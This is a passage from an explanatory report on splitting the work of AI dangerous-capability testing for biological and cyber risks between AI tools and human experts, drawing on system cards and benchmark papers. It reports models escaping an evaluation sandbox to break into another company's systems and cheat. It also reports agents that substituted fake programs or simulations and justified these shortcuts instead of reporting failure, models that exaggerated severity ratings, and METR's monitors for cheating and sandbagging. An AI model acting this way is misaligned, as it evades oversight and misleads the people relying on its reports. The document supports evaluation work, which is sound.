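# Dividing the Testing of AI Models for Biological and Cyber Dangers Between AI Tools and Human Experts

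## What has to be done to find out whether an AI model is dangerous?

A dangerous-capability assessment tests whether an AI model could materially help someone cause severe harm, such as an attack with biological weapons or a cyberattack. AI developers do most of this testing before they release a model, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also run tests. Some developers' safety policies set thresholds, which are levels of capability that trigger stronger safeguards. These developers use evidence from the assessment to decide whether a model has reached one.

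Much of the work is engineering, statistics and writing. Some of it needs a domain expert, a person with professional knowledge of the hazard, such as a virologist, a biodefence specialist or a penetration tester (who looks for weak points in computer systems by breaking into them with the owner's permission). A smaller part needs a cleared expert, a domain expert whom a government has authorised to see classified information. Clearance gives the expert access to what governments know about weapons programmes and the people who run them, but no additional technical skill.

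The assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, is a good example to follow from start to finish. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the long document that accompanied the release, covers the tests and how the company reached its decision. An assessment like this has eleven steps, which overlap in practice. For example, Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 repeatedly during training as well as at the end.

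| Step | What it produces | Who usually does it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | A description of the harm, the attacker and the obstacle a model might remove | Domain experts and, for state programmes, cleared experts |
| Test design | A set of tests, each with a score that would reassure or worry | The developer's specialist team and outside specialist firms |
| Building questions and environments | Questions, answer keys, marking schemes (rubrics), simulated networks | Domain experts and engineers |
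| Harness | Software that gives the model its tasks, tools and limits, runs it and records what it does | Engineers |
| Elicitation | The prompts, tools and settings that draw out the model's best performance | Engineers and researchers |
| Running | Scores and transcripts from many attempts | Engineers |
| Grading | A mark for each answer | Software, an autograder (an AI model that scores another model's answers) or domain experts |
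| Human comparison groups | Scores for people, with and without the model | Paid participants and trial staff |
| Statistics | Estimates, margins of error, comparisons with thresholds | Researchers |
| Report | A written account of what the model can do | Specialist teams, with separate reviewers |
| Decision | Release or not, and under which safeguards | Senior officers of the company |

### Threat model and test design

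A threat model has to name a harm, an attacker and whatever currently stops that attacker. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), Carter Musheno's guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compares what an attacker has to rungs on a ladder. Every attacker starts with some rungs, such as money, training or a laboratory, and an AI model may add others. The same model can help a well-equipped laboratory a good deal and a novice with no materials very little, so a test result means little unless the testers specify the attacker.

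For Opus 4.6, Anthropic considered two kinds of attacker in biology. The first had a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, and wanted to make and use a weapon. The second was a state programme with moderate resources, which a model might help by designing new weapons or speeding up existing work. Anthropic called the threshold for the state programme CBRN-4 (for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), and the open question in biology was whether Opus 4.6 had reached it. In cyber, Anthropic worried about unskilled groups attacking poorly defended targets at scale, and about poorly resourced states gaining the abilities of the best hacking units. Its policy at the time set no formal threshold for cyber.

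Lack of security clearance already causes problems at this step. Anthropic admitted that it had a limited understanding of the attackers and the capabilities that matter to them, partly because it could not access the relevant information. It leaves all testing for nuclear and radiological weapons to the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which shares only high-level metrics and guidance with the company to protect sensitive information.

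To turn a threat model into tests, evaluators divide a long process into pieces small enough to measure. *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* (Cai, 2025) describes how SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that builds tests for AI developers, does this. Each test should measure one capability, and a suite of tests covers one route of attack. If the feared route changes, the tests can be recombined.

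Testers also have to decide what each score would show. Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests, on which a low score lets the company conclude that the model lacks a dangerous ability. A high score means only that the company can't rule the ability out. Rule-in tests set a higher bar, and passing one is evidence that the model has the ability. On a pair of long virology tasks, for example, Anthropic treated a score below 50% as ruling out its lower biological threshold and a score above 80% as pointing to it, with further testing for anything in between. Opus 4.6's best scores in five attempts were 79% on one task and 90% on the other.

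### Three kinds of test and their cost in expert time

Automatically marked tests are the most common kind. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, for example, consists of practical laboratory problems, many with images, where the model must pick out every correct statement and no incorrect one. Opus 4.6 did this on 48.3% of the questions, against an average of 22.1% for expert virologists working in their own specialities. The cyber equivalent is the capture-the-flag challenge, a puzzle in which the solver breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, which software can check. Domain experts first write the problems, agree on the answers and sit the test themselves. After that, a developer can run the test on every version of every model with almost no further expert time, until models score so high that the test no longer distinguishes between them, which is called saturation.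 Ho and Berg (2025) estimated in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that question sets of this kind made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

In expert red teaming, domain experts question the model freely, looking for the help an attacker would want. Anthropic brought in more than a dozen virologists, immunologists, synthetic biologists and biosecurity researchers to test Opus 4.6. They found that it summarised literature and produced ideas quickly and broadly, but was poor at telling valuable ideas from implausible ones. CAISI ran its own biological red teaming over one week with other US government partners. Experts have to repeat all of this work for each new model, and their findings are largely opinion, which is hard to compare from one year's panel to the next.

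An uplift trial measures how much better people perform with the model than with other sources such as a search engine. In one of the trials for Opus 4.6, Anthropic divided twenty molecular biologists with doctorates into a group that had the model and a group that had only the internet, and gave each person up to 20 hours over three days to write a detailed plan for a novel piece of biological work. That comes to as much as 400 hours of participants' time, not counting the time of the several expert graders, some of them former government personnel, who read the plans. A trial in which people do the laboratory work takes far more resources. Ho and Berg thought developers might manage one regularly, perhaps every six months, rather than for each release.

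Automated tests are cheaper than red teaming and uplift trials, but they can no longer replace them. By February 2026, Anthropic considered its automated tests for the higher biological threshold largely saturated, and it relied mainly on red teaming and uplift trials to judge Opus 4.6. Those take so long that Anthropic ran them on an earlier version of the model and used the automated scores to check that the two versions were comparable.

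### Building, running and marking

Anthropic relied on outside organizations for much of the work of building its tests. SecureBio and the firms Deloitte and Signature Science helped develop its long virology tasks, and Faculty.ai worked on tests of computational biology and helped set their lower and upper thresholds. Expert partners helped write the cyber challenges, and Anthropic consulted experts to estimate roughly how long each would take a person. More ambitious cyber tests use a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which the model has to move from machine to machine as an intruder would.

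The harness then has to make the test realistic while keeping the model's actions inside the test environment. For Opus 4.6, it gave the model a code editor, several command-line sessions and standard penetration-testing tools. Containment used to be a minor part of this job, but in July 2026, according to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to get information that helped them cheat on the test.

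Testers have to elicit a model's full abilities, because a model that refuses a question or lacks a tool it needs looks safer than it is. Anthropic's staff therefore used "helpful-only" versions of Opus 4.6, with the safety training removed, and they read through the failures and rewrote the prompts to fix them. They also reported the highest score that any version reached. The set-up can make a large difference even outside biology and cyber: Opus 4.6 made a piece of code 190 times faster in Anthropic's standard set-up and 427 times faster in an experimental one. The engineers also used the model itself to debug the testing software, which brings problems of its own.

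Test results also depend on how many attempts the model gets. On Cybench, a public collection of capture-the-flag challenges, Opus 4.6 solved 93% of the challenges Anthropic ran when it had one try at each, and all of them when it had thirty. Which figure matters depends on the attacker's situation, because some break-ins allow unlimited retries and others end at the first alarm.

Marking can mean checking answers against a key or spending days reading. In the computational biology tests, software scored the model on a continuous scale, and staff from Anthropic and experts from Faculty.ai then read the transcripts to see how the model had reached its score. For the trial with the twenty biologists, Anthropic's criterion, written down in advance, was a statistically significant difference between the groups, with at least some participants succeeding completely. Fixing the criterion beforehand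 stops a team from choosing the interpretation it prefers after seeing the results.

### Four hazard judgements

Hazard judgement means deciding whether a question, an answer or a model's overall ability matters for real-world harm. It covers four decisions that people often treat as the same, and an expert may be well qualified to make one but not another.

Before a model is tested, someone must decide whether each test question is relevant to harm. Ho and Berg rated the Virology Capabilities Test well above two other common biology tests for relevance, because it tests practical knowledge that would matter for producing a pathogen. In part of LAB-Bench, a test of general research skills, the model has to spot errors that the test's makers inserted into published laboratory protocols. Ho and Berg pointed out that an attacker could simply look up the correct protocol.

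Whether an answer is correct is a narrower question, which a specialist in the subject can usually settle without thinking about attackers. Sometimes an experiment can settle it too. Cai reported that SecureBio had validated some model-written protocols in the laboratory.

A model's correct answer may not help an attacker, who might have found it anyway or might lack the equipment to use it. CSIS compares two studies. In one, non-experts using a leading AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, a laboratory trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether people completed a multistage task. To judge danger from the first result, testers need to know what actually holds attackers back, and for state programmes much of that knowledge is classified.

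The remaining decision is whether the model as a whole has crossed a threshold, and no single score can settle it. Opus 4.6 was the first Anthropic model to exceed the rule-out scores on all six computational biology tasks, and it more than doubled the expert average in virology, yet the company judged that it fell short of CBRN-4. Which scores count as worrying is also a matter of opinion. In its virology uplift trial, Anthropic had planned to treat an average of fewer than 4.5 critical mistakes, out of a possible 18, as an important warning. After consulting experts, it lowered the figure to 1.8, which makes the warning harder to trigger. The change made no difference this time, because the group using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6.

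### Who decides

Three specialist teams at Anthropic (biology, cyber and a new one called Takeoff Intel) tested Opus 4.6 and summarised their findings in a Capabilities Report. A separate team, Alignment Stress Testing, reviewed and criticised the report. Anthropic consulted outside experts on the final results, Takeoff Intel issued a final version of the report, and Alignment Stress Testing commented on that too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, whom the policy makes responsible, then made the decision. CAISI and UK AISI tested the model independently before release and were to receive a lightly redacted copy of the report. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 with the safeguards it already used for the lower biological threshold, and conceded that the case for ruling out the higher threshold was less clear than it would have liked.

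The company has since replaced that version of its policy. According to an unofficial summary, *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, the new version puts less emphasis on rule-in and rule-out thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk, and the Responsible Scaling Officer still makes the determination. Anthropic now also publishes separate Risk Reports, which weigh a model's capabilities together with its safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes a revised threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons and a review by Claude of the company's assessment of misalignment risk.

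Anthropic has renamed its biological thresholds and changed their emphasis. Its *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says that a model reaches CB-1 when it can meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model reaches CB-2 when it can functionally replace the rare expert talent that limits the development of new weapons. The company therefore now has to judge how well a model can substitute for scarce specialists, who are also the people best able to make that judgment.

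Anthropic also saves some effort by comparing new models with ones it has already assessed. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 places that model below CB-2 partly because it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of the weaknesses that had ruled out CB-2 for the earlier model. The account of the smaller Sonnet 5.5 on Anthropic's Transparency Hub starts from the finding that it is less capable than Opus 5.5 on most tests. Such comparisons are sensible as long as the first model in the chain was assessed thoroughly.

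Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that UK AISI, METR and Frontier Design tested Mythos 5.2, a November 2026 model, before its release. The public version, Fable 5.2, blocks most biology research tasks and high-risk cyber tasks, and vetted organisations can apply for the less restricted version. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the results of Anthropic's biological exercise with expert teams. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of CB-2. The blogger agreed, but objected that the company had not made clear what higher number would have changed its conclusion.

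## Which steps can AI take over first?

A step is a good early candidate for AI if a person or software can easily check its output, it requires little hazardous knowledge, it recurs often enough to justify automating it, and its errors show up before anyone relies on the result.

It matters most that the AI's work is easy to check, because otherwise the expert who was meant to save time has to redo the work as a reviewer. UK AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes an example, in which the institute's engineers used AI models to look for weaknesses in a staging copy of their own research platform. The easiest method to set up was to point a coding tool at the source code and ask for a security review. It produced the most findings rated "high" or "critical", but many were less serious than their ratings or impossible to exploit. The most experienced engineers had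 to sort through them, so this method took the most human time. Computing for the whole two-week project cost less than £1,000.

Steps that require hazardous knowledge are harder to hand to AI. Engineers can give ordinary code to any AI tool, but a tool that works on weapons information needs looser safeguards and tighter access, and it may still lack the classified facts. Steps also differ in how often they are repeated. A developer runs the same test harness on every version of every model but rewrites its threat model only occasionally. A crash in the harness takes an afternoon to fix, while a mistake in the threat model may be discovered only after release, or never.

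The table ranks the steps of an assessment by these four criteria. It separates cyber environments from biology questions because, although the same teams often build both, they are checked in very different ways. It also adds log reading, which takes up much of the time between running a test and grading it. The order is a judgement, since most published measurements concern building cyber environments and there is much less evidence about the other steps.

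| Place | Step | Cheap to check | Little hazardous knowledge | Repeated often | Errors show early | Main reason for its place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Running (scheduling, data handling) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Ordinary software can spot a missing or failed run |
| 2 | Harness | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Bad code usually fails at once, though a quiet fault can lower a model's score |
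| 3 | Statistics | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | A second program can repeat the sums, but not choose the right comparison |
| 4 | Building cyber environments | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Software can confirm that an attack works, but not that the target is realistic |
| 5 | Reading logs | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | A person can quickly check a flagged passage, but not everything the reader passed over |
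| 6 | Elicitation | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | A higher score proves that a change helped, but nobody can see the ability that stays hidden |
| 7 | Report drafting | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Editors can check figures against records, but omissions are hard to notice |
| 8 | Grading | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Easy with an answer key, hard with free text |
| 9 | Building biology questions | No | No | Partly | No | An expert or an experiment has to confirm the answer |
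| 10 | Human comparison groups | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | People have to do the tasks themselves |
| 11 | Test design | No | No | No | No | Someone must decide what each score would show about harm |
| 12 | Threat model | No | No | No | No | Much of the knowledge is scarce or classified |
| 13 | Decision | No | No | No | No | Officers of the company answer for it, and mistakes appear after release |

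The steps near the bottom are hard to hand over to AI for different reasons. AI can book participants and clean the data for an uplift trial, but the trial measures people, so they have to spend the time doing the tasks themselves. A better model couldn't supply the restricted information missing from Anthropic's threat models. AI already drafts questions and autograders mark many answers, but in biology an expert still has to confirm that the answer key is right.

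### Running tests and handling the data

Ordinary software already does much of the scheduling, even where AI agents do the work. *CVE-Factory* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents that turns public reports of software flaws into working tests. A central program starts each agent, runs a script to check its output, and sends any fault back to the agent that wrote the file. An agent's work counts as finished only when it passes this check, and the program gives up after three failed retries. Running twenty jobs in parallel, the system processed 215 flaws in under five hours.

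AI can also sort and label data quickly. The US National Vulnerability Database labels each known flaw by type, and test builders use such labels to choose a balanced set of targets. In a small timing study, *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?* (2026) found that three people with security knowledge took a median of 251 seconds per flaw, compared with 61.7 seconds for an AI agent with the same evidence. About 27,000 flaws were waiting for this kind of processing at the end of 2025. In a simulation, one person fell further behind each month, while one copy of the agent cleared the labelling backlog within a few months. These results compare only speed, and the study still called for human oversight of the final labels.

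### Harness code and sandboxes

Teams that build cyber tests have tended to write their own code each time to set up isolated machines, connect the model to its tools, and start runs. UK AISI's open-source package *Inspect Cyber* is meant to end this repetition. AISI said that the repeated work took time away from designing the test environments, and that teams struggled to use one another's tests or reproduce their results.

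The package builds on Inspect, AISI's general framework for testing models, and defines a cyber test in two configuration files, one for the evaluation and one for the infrastructure it needs. A researcher can then produce variants that give the model different instructions or tools, and confirm that the task is solvable. Without that check, a model might fail because a server never started or because the weakness it is meant to exploit is missing, and the failure would look like a lack of ability.

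A fixed format should also make the work easier to hand to AI, since two short files with a set structure are easier to write than a whole harness, and software can test them immediately. However, AISI's evidence for the benefits is its own experience. It had used the package internally for several months, on tasks ranging from simple capture-the-flag challenges to simulated company networks and national infrastructure, and called it "remarkably straightforward, robust, and powerful". It gave no figures for time saved, and it was writing about human developers rather than AI tools. The evidence that developers already use AI for this work is also weak, because Anthropic gave no measure of how much Opus 4.6 had helped its engineers debug the testing software.

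A harness can run without errors and still understate what a model can do. On a set of security-repair tasks, Luo and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 42% with one agent program and 28% with another. They attributed the gap to the programs' standing instructions, because the weaker program never required the model to run tests before it stopped. Neither program crashed, so a team that had used only the weaker one would not have known it was missing a third of the model's score. AI tools can try dozens of prompts and programs and keep the best, which is why elicitation ranks fairly high in the table, though people still have to decide when to end the search.

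Sandboxes need a stricter check than the rest of the harness. Given the Hugging Face escape, a security engineer should review an AI-written sandbox even if it passes every automatic test.

### Building cyber environments

A cyber test needs a target with a real weakness, and proof that an attacker can exploit it. The public list of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) supplies thousands of candidates, but an entry often contains little more than a description and some links. Somebody has to find the affected version of the software, install it and its dependencies, and write a working attack. *CVE-Bench* (2025), a set of tests that people built by hand from such entries, put the work at 5 to 24 person-hours per weakness.

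Several groups have since given this job to teams of AI agents. In *SEC-bench*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2025) worked on memory errors in C and C++ programs. In *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) attempted a year's worth of flaws in many programming languages. Luo and colleagues did the same with flaws from May to December 2025. In *RangeFactory*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) joined existing single-flaw environments into small networks that an intruder must cross one machine at a time.

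| Study | Working environments | Average cost or time | Checking beyond the automatic tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 200 of 898 (22%) | $0.87 | Two security engineers inspected all 200 |
| Ullah and colleagues | 428 of 841 (51%) | $2.77 | Manual analysis of 50 successes and 50 failures |
| Luo and colleagues | 312 of 554 (56%) | 48 minutes | Manual check of all 499 claimed successes |
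| Jiang and colleagues | 1,148 of 1,840 (62%) | 16.2 minutes | Audit of a random 150 |

These rates can't be used as a ranking because the groups chose flaws of different difficulty and set different requirements. The cost figures leave out the people in the last column. Luo and colleagues claimed a speedup of 6 to 30 times by comparing their 48 minutes, which excludes the manual check, with the hours that experts had reported for other tasks.

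Dividing the work among agents made a large difference. In small comparisons, Ullah and colleagues and Luo and colleagues both found that a single agent doing all the work reproduced no flaws. Luo and colleagues' system has six stages. One agent gathers information, a second writes the tests and a reference fix, and a third builds the environment without seeing the tests or the fix, so that it can't tailor the target to them. Further agents then confirm that the flaw is present, that the fix removes it, and that the whole package works together. This system reproduced 90% of the 31 flaws on which the single agent had failed.

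A manual check of that system found that 187 of the 499 environments it had reported as successes were faulty. The most common fault, in 94 cases, was that an agent had written a small imitation of the vulnerable program instead of installing the real one. In 42 of these cases, the original was unavailable because its owner had deleted it or put it behind a paywall. The researchers traced many of the others to an early point when an agent noted that the real program was too complex. Later agents accepted this as a reason to use an imitation, sometimes including the agent assigned to catch imitations.

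This also bears on the results of Ullah and colleagues, who used AI critics to read each agent's logs. By their own count, removing the critics raised false reproductions by 47%. But they examined only 50 of the successes by hand, so the total of 428 depends mainly on the critics. The total may be right, but after what happened to the claims in the other study, checking all 428 by hand would be more useful than adding another few hundred environments.

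Lee and colleagues used a stricter automatic check based on sanitizers, tools that monitor how a program handles memory and report errors. An attack counted only if it triggered the expected error report, and a fix counted only if the report disappeared. The two engineers still had to deal with bug reports that contained the official fix, which a model under test could have copied, and with 17 fixes that didn't apply properly to the version of the software in the test. AI agents that build test tasks outside security also need a lot of correction. *VADE* (2026), a system that builds finance and law tasks from professional documents, had to repair at least 76.7% of the tasks it delivered, and it used more computing to verify tasks than to find them.

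How far agents get also depends on the system they are tested on. *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025) tested three leading agent programs on 80 web flaws and found that they could handle simple software libraries but consistently failed when a service had several components and a login. A few months later, Luo and colleagues had slightly more success with two-part systems than with single programs, because most of the two-part systems were a standard web application with a database. Their success rate dropped for systems with three or four parts.

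*ReproBench* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents only the identifying number of a flaw in an internet-connected device. The agents had to find the device's software, unpack it, run it on a simulated version of the right hardware and trigger the flaw. Five models tried 30 flaws three times each. Counting each model's best attempt at each flaw, they succeeded in 8 of 150 cases (5.3%). In 45.3% of all runs, the agent attacked a simulation instead of the real software, the same kind of substitution that the manual inspection found in the easier setting. The models tested included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Stronger models have appeared since, so the success rate may already be out of date.

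### How UK AISI designs a cyber range

UK AISI has tracked models' hacking ability since 2023, first with questions in a chat window, then with capture-the-flag challenges, and then with simulated attacks that take many steps. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about the institute's own work, Ghanem (2025) explains why the challenges were no longer enough. Most run on Linux servers, in a few containers (lightweight isolated environments) where every machine can see every other. A real company network has Windows machines, sections closed off from one another, many dead ends and security staff watching for intruders. Much of a real attack is tedious exploration, which challenge designers leave out because it would bore players. Ghanem thought this exploration was probably among the bottlenecks most worth measuring.

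AISI builds its cyber ranges on powerful physical servers that each run many virtual machines, so designers can use several operating systems, put firewalls between parts of the network and install the monitoring tools a defender would use. The institute decided against extending its container-based set-up, which would still have struggled with operating systems other than Linux and with realistic monitoring. The ranges assume that the attacker already has a foothold, so they leave out the stage of tricking an employee into giving up a password. Besides checking whether the model found a hidden string, they can measure outcomes such as whether it got data out, set off an alarm or changed the behaviour of simulated industrial equipment.

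The hardest part to automate is making the range coherent. In Ghanem's example, a document on one machine reveals something about the design of another part of the network, and a capable intruder notices. He said that tools that generate ranges automatically tend to lose such connections, because they pick weaknesses from a stock and join them in different orders. The agents of Jiang and colleagues work similarly, with a stock of 239 flaws and five network templates. They check that each flaw gives the attacker what the next one requires, and then run the whole attack. But every path has three steps, and the 1,148 ranges contain only 287 different chains, each repeated with four sets of background machines. Such ranges are good for measuring whether a model can keep an attack going. In 24.5% to 47.0% of the runs where a model broke into the first machine, it failed to finish. The ranges are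 probably less useful for measuring whether a model notices a clue like the one in Ghanem's example.

Choosing a believable attack route, placing the clues and dead ends, and deciding what a defender would see still require an experienced attacker. AI can do more of the installation, the network settings and the repeated checks that the route still works. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) says that generated cyber ranges may be "structurally correct but substantively limited", and treats checking them against real threats as an open problem. Public threat reports don't fill the gap. *ARENA* (2026) cites research which found that they give no version for the great majority of the software they mention, so an analyst has to work out which version to install.

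People with these skills are scarce. Ghanem said this is because they are busy defending real networks. AISI has bought in some of the expertise. A sales brochure for training by the security company SpecterOps (2026) quotes AISI thanking the company for "designing and building the cyber ranges" behind the institute's research on multi-step attacks. AISI also recruits its own builders, advertising for a *Cybersecurity Engineer* to design ranges, challenges and the infrastructure to run them.

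Demand for such people may grow. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a RAND Corporation study by Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), concluded that models had become too capable for the simpler settings and that assessments probably need active defenders who can detect and counter an attack. Those tests are much more complex and expensive to build, and their results depend on the defenders' skill.

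### Reading logs

A log records everything the model did during a run. Testers can't tell from scores alone whether the model failed because the task was too hard, a tool broke, or the model wasn't trying. Nobody can read all the logs from hundreds or thousands of runs, and Ghanem said that automatic graders were useful at that scale for summarising how far the model got and where it got stuck.

Ullah and colleagues provide some of the few figures on how well AI models can check other agents' work. Their AI critics read the logs of the agents that built environments and wrote attacks, looking for shortcuts that the researchers had already catalogued. Without the critics, the system reproduced only 8 of 15 flaws that it could reliably reproduce with them. When checking attack logs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted almost everything, while OpenAI's o3 rejected sound work over formatting details.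 The critics the researchers chose still tended to reject good work more often than they accepted bad work, which is the safer error when building a test set but wastes some of the output.

An AI that reads logs can also rely too much on the explanations in them. Luo and colleagues tried an AI judge in place of their human inspectors, and its first version wrongly passed 16 of 70 cases, mostly because it accepted explanations left by earlier agents. They rewrote its instructions so that it ignored those explanations and checked for ten categories of fault. The new version agreed with the human reviewers on all 500 cases. This result needs confirming on material from other researchers, but if it holds up, the AI judge would remove most of the human checking from their process.

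METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, uses automated monitors to catch cheating and deliberate underperformance in its test runs. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reports improvements to these monitors but gives no accuracy figures. In a related experiment, METR gave agents a side task and had another model review their actions. How often the reviewer caught them depended on the relative strength of the two models. A model that reads logs therefore has to be about as capable as the models it checks, and for the newest model that may mean using the model to read its own logs. METR has also published MALT, a collection of behaviours that undermine tests. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), UK AISI has used it to compare how reliably different monitors detect these behaviours.

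The AI scorer that He and colleagues used had to cite a file or a line of the log for every point it awarded. This kind of rule makes human checking much faster, since the reviewer can go straight to the evidence. It helps less with catching what the AI missed, so people still have to read a random sample of the logs in which the AI found no concerns.

### Statistics and reports

AI tools are well suited to the calculations in an assessment because a second program can repeat them and analysts can test the code on invented data with known answers. Developers and institutes have published almost nothing on how often AI makes mistakes in this work or how much time it saves.

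The choice of calculation is harder to check. From the same inspection, Luo and colleagues could have reported that 63% of the claimed successes were genuine or that 56% of all attempts succeeded. Their headline figure was 66.2%, which leaves out flaws they considered impossible to reproduce. He and colleagues counted the best of three attempts, and Ullah and colleagues reran failed attempts, up to three runs in all. Each of these choices is defensible, and an AI tool could do any of the calculations correctly while the reader still drew the wrong conclusion. For safety thresholds, people should make such choices before the scores arrive, as Anthropic did for its trial with twenty biologists. Even specialists can miss errors until after publication. METR's 2026 report lists a correction to a modelling error in its work on time horizons, which estimate how long a task a model can complete.

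No comparable measurement exists for report drafting. Claude's review in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* is of little help, because reviewing a finished document is a different job from writing one. The nearest evidence is discouraging. In AISI's exercise, the models wrote their own severity ratings and exaggerated many of the problems. The agents that He and colleagues tested switched to a simulation instead of reporting that they had failed, and the agents of Luo and colleagues wrote justifications for their shortcuts. So an agent that ran the tests shouldn't write the only account of them. A drafting tool would be much easier to trust if it worked from stored scores and linked each claim to a record as He and colleagues required of their scorer. Cyber and biology teams could both use it, although the passages on what the scores mean for an attacker would still need an expert.

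### Why cyber automates earlier than biology

Software can often check whether a cyberattack worked, because the program crashes, a hidden string appears, or the attacker reaches a machine that was supposed to be closed. Jiang and colleagues placed an objective on each machine in a cyber range, hid the objectives from the agent testing the range, and accepted the range only if the agent reached every objective in order. Because a failed attempt takes minutes and costs a dollar or two, agents can read the error, change something and try again. When Ullah and colleagues removed this feedback, their system went from succeeding on all 15 flaws to succeeding on 5.

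Software checks can be wrong too. In one example from that study, an agent's first checking script looked only for the name of a particular error in the program's output, which a fake attack could have printed. A person could find that weakness by reading a page of code. After a critic objected, the revised script confirmed that the right version of the software was installed and that the error came from the right part of its code.

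Testing a laboratory protocol, unlike testing code, requires people to carry it out with materials and equipment over days or weeks, and a failure may be due to the protocol or to the person following it. A developer couldn't repeat SecureBio's laboratory checks for thousands of answers after every change to a model. A responsible laboratory wouldn't run the most dangerous experiments at all, so the answer key for those depends on the agreement of experts, and an AI tool that writes or marks the material has no independent result to learn from. Even if a protocol is correct, a novice may not be able to follow it, which is why the trial with 153 participants had to put people in a laboratory.

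How much AI can take over depends on the kind of task, and each field has exceptions. Software scores Anthropic's computational biology tests, so AI can build and run much more of them than of tests about handling a virus. Harness code, scheduling and statistics are nearly the same in both fields. Some cyber outputs still have no simple check. Ghanem said in early 2025 that human grading was still the fastest way for AISI to learn anything from model-written malware, partly because a model could use so many different techniques.

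## Can AI write the test questions?

An AI model can write a plausible biology question in seconds, but drafting questions is only one of six jobs in making a test. Test makers also have to choose what to test, format and vary the questions, remove duplicates, check the answers, and judge whether a correct answer would help an attacker.

Formatting questions, writing variations and removing duplicates are clerical tasks, and ordinary software can do much of this work. Drafting is partly clerical, because a model can phrase a question once an expert has chosen its topic, but a realistic request for help often contains details that people learn only in a laboratory. Checking an answer takes a specialist in the subject. Choosing what to test and judging whether the answer would help an attacker are hazard judgements. Mistakes in these judgements are hard to notice, because questions that are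 difficult and correct but harmless look like a good test to non-specialists.

### Choosing what to test

The Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark (B3), a set of 1,010 questions and instructions about bacterial weapons, began with a plan of what an attacker would have to do. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I*, Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) divided an attack into broad categories of activity, the categories into elements, and the elements into tasks. For each task they listed the queries an attacker might need to answer. Each query leads to one or more prompts, the exact words that go into the model. Evaluators can trace any prompt back to its task and add up the results for any part of the attack.

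The team wanted this structure because earlier tests were large collections of unconnected questions. Suppose a model fails 75% of the questions about practical know-how, but the 25% it answers correctly add up to fairly complete instructions for one task. Its low score would understate the danger. Ten or twenty questions may also depend on the same piece of knowledge, making a small improvement in a model look like a large one. Ackerman and colleagues also thought existing tests paid too little attention to unskilled attackers and to the non-biological parts of an attack, such as choosing a target.

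They admitted that, as far as they knew, nobody who builds these tests has ever planned or carried out a biological attack, so test makers have to reason from past cases. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on biological tasks, recommends studying past attempts at bioterrorism alongside what new technology might make possible. *DRYLAB-Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents design mutations, took its eight risk categories from public documents such as the Biological Weapons Convention and the EU's AI Act. Two computational biologists then led the scenario design and used AI models only as assistants.

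AI could probably write a first draft of a plan from public documents, since that is mostly reading and sorting, but the draft would lack anything not found in them.

### Four ways of building a biology test

Four recent question sets divided the remaining work very differently. B3 began with a large pool of candidate questions and cut it down. Specialists wrote all of *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), built at SecureBio, and all of *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026), built at two biotechnology firms. Both test whether a model refuses dangerous requests and answers legitimate ones. An AI model wrote the fourth set because O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) needed a quick way to measure what their models knew. Their paper, *Deep Ignorance*, studied whether removing text about dangerous biology from a model's training data makes the model safer.

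| Question set | Where the questions came from | Checks and cuts | Final size |
|---|---|---|---|
| B3 | Web-based prompt generation, red teaming and existing tests | Removal of duplicates, comparison with web search, quality control | 1,010 from over 7,000 candidates |
| BioTIER | 15 specialists with doctorates, writing by hand | Three rounds of expert review, then AI scoring to find gaps in coverage | 542 |
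| BioSecBench-Refusal | 14 specialists | Peer review within the team | 107 |
| Deep Ignorance | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working from abstracts of papers | Three criteria written into the prompt | 1,000 |

The published figures are numbers of people and questions rather than hours, so they give only a rough idea of the expert time required.

#### B3

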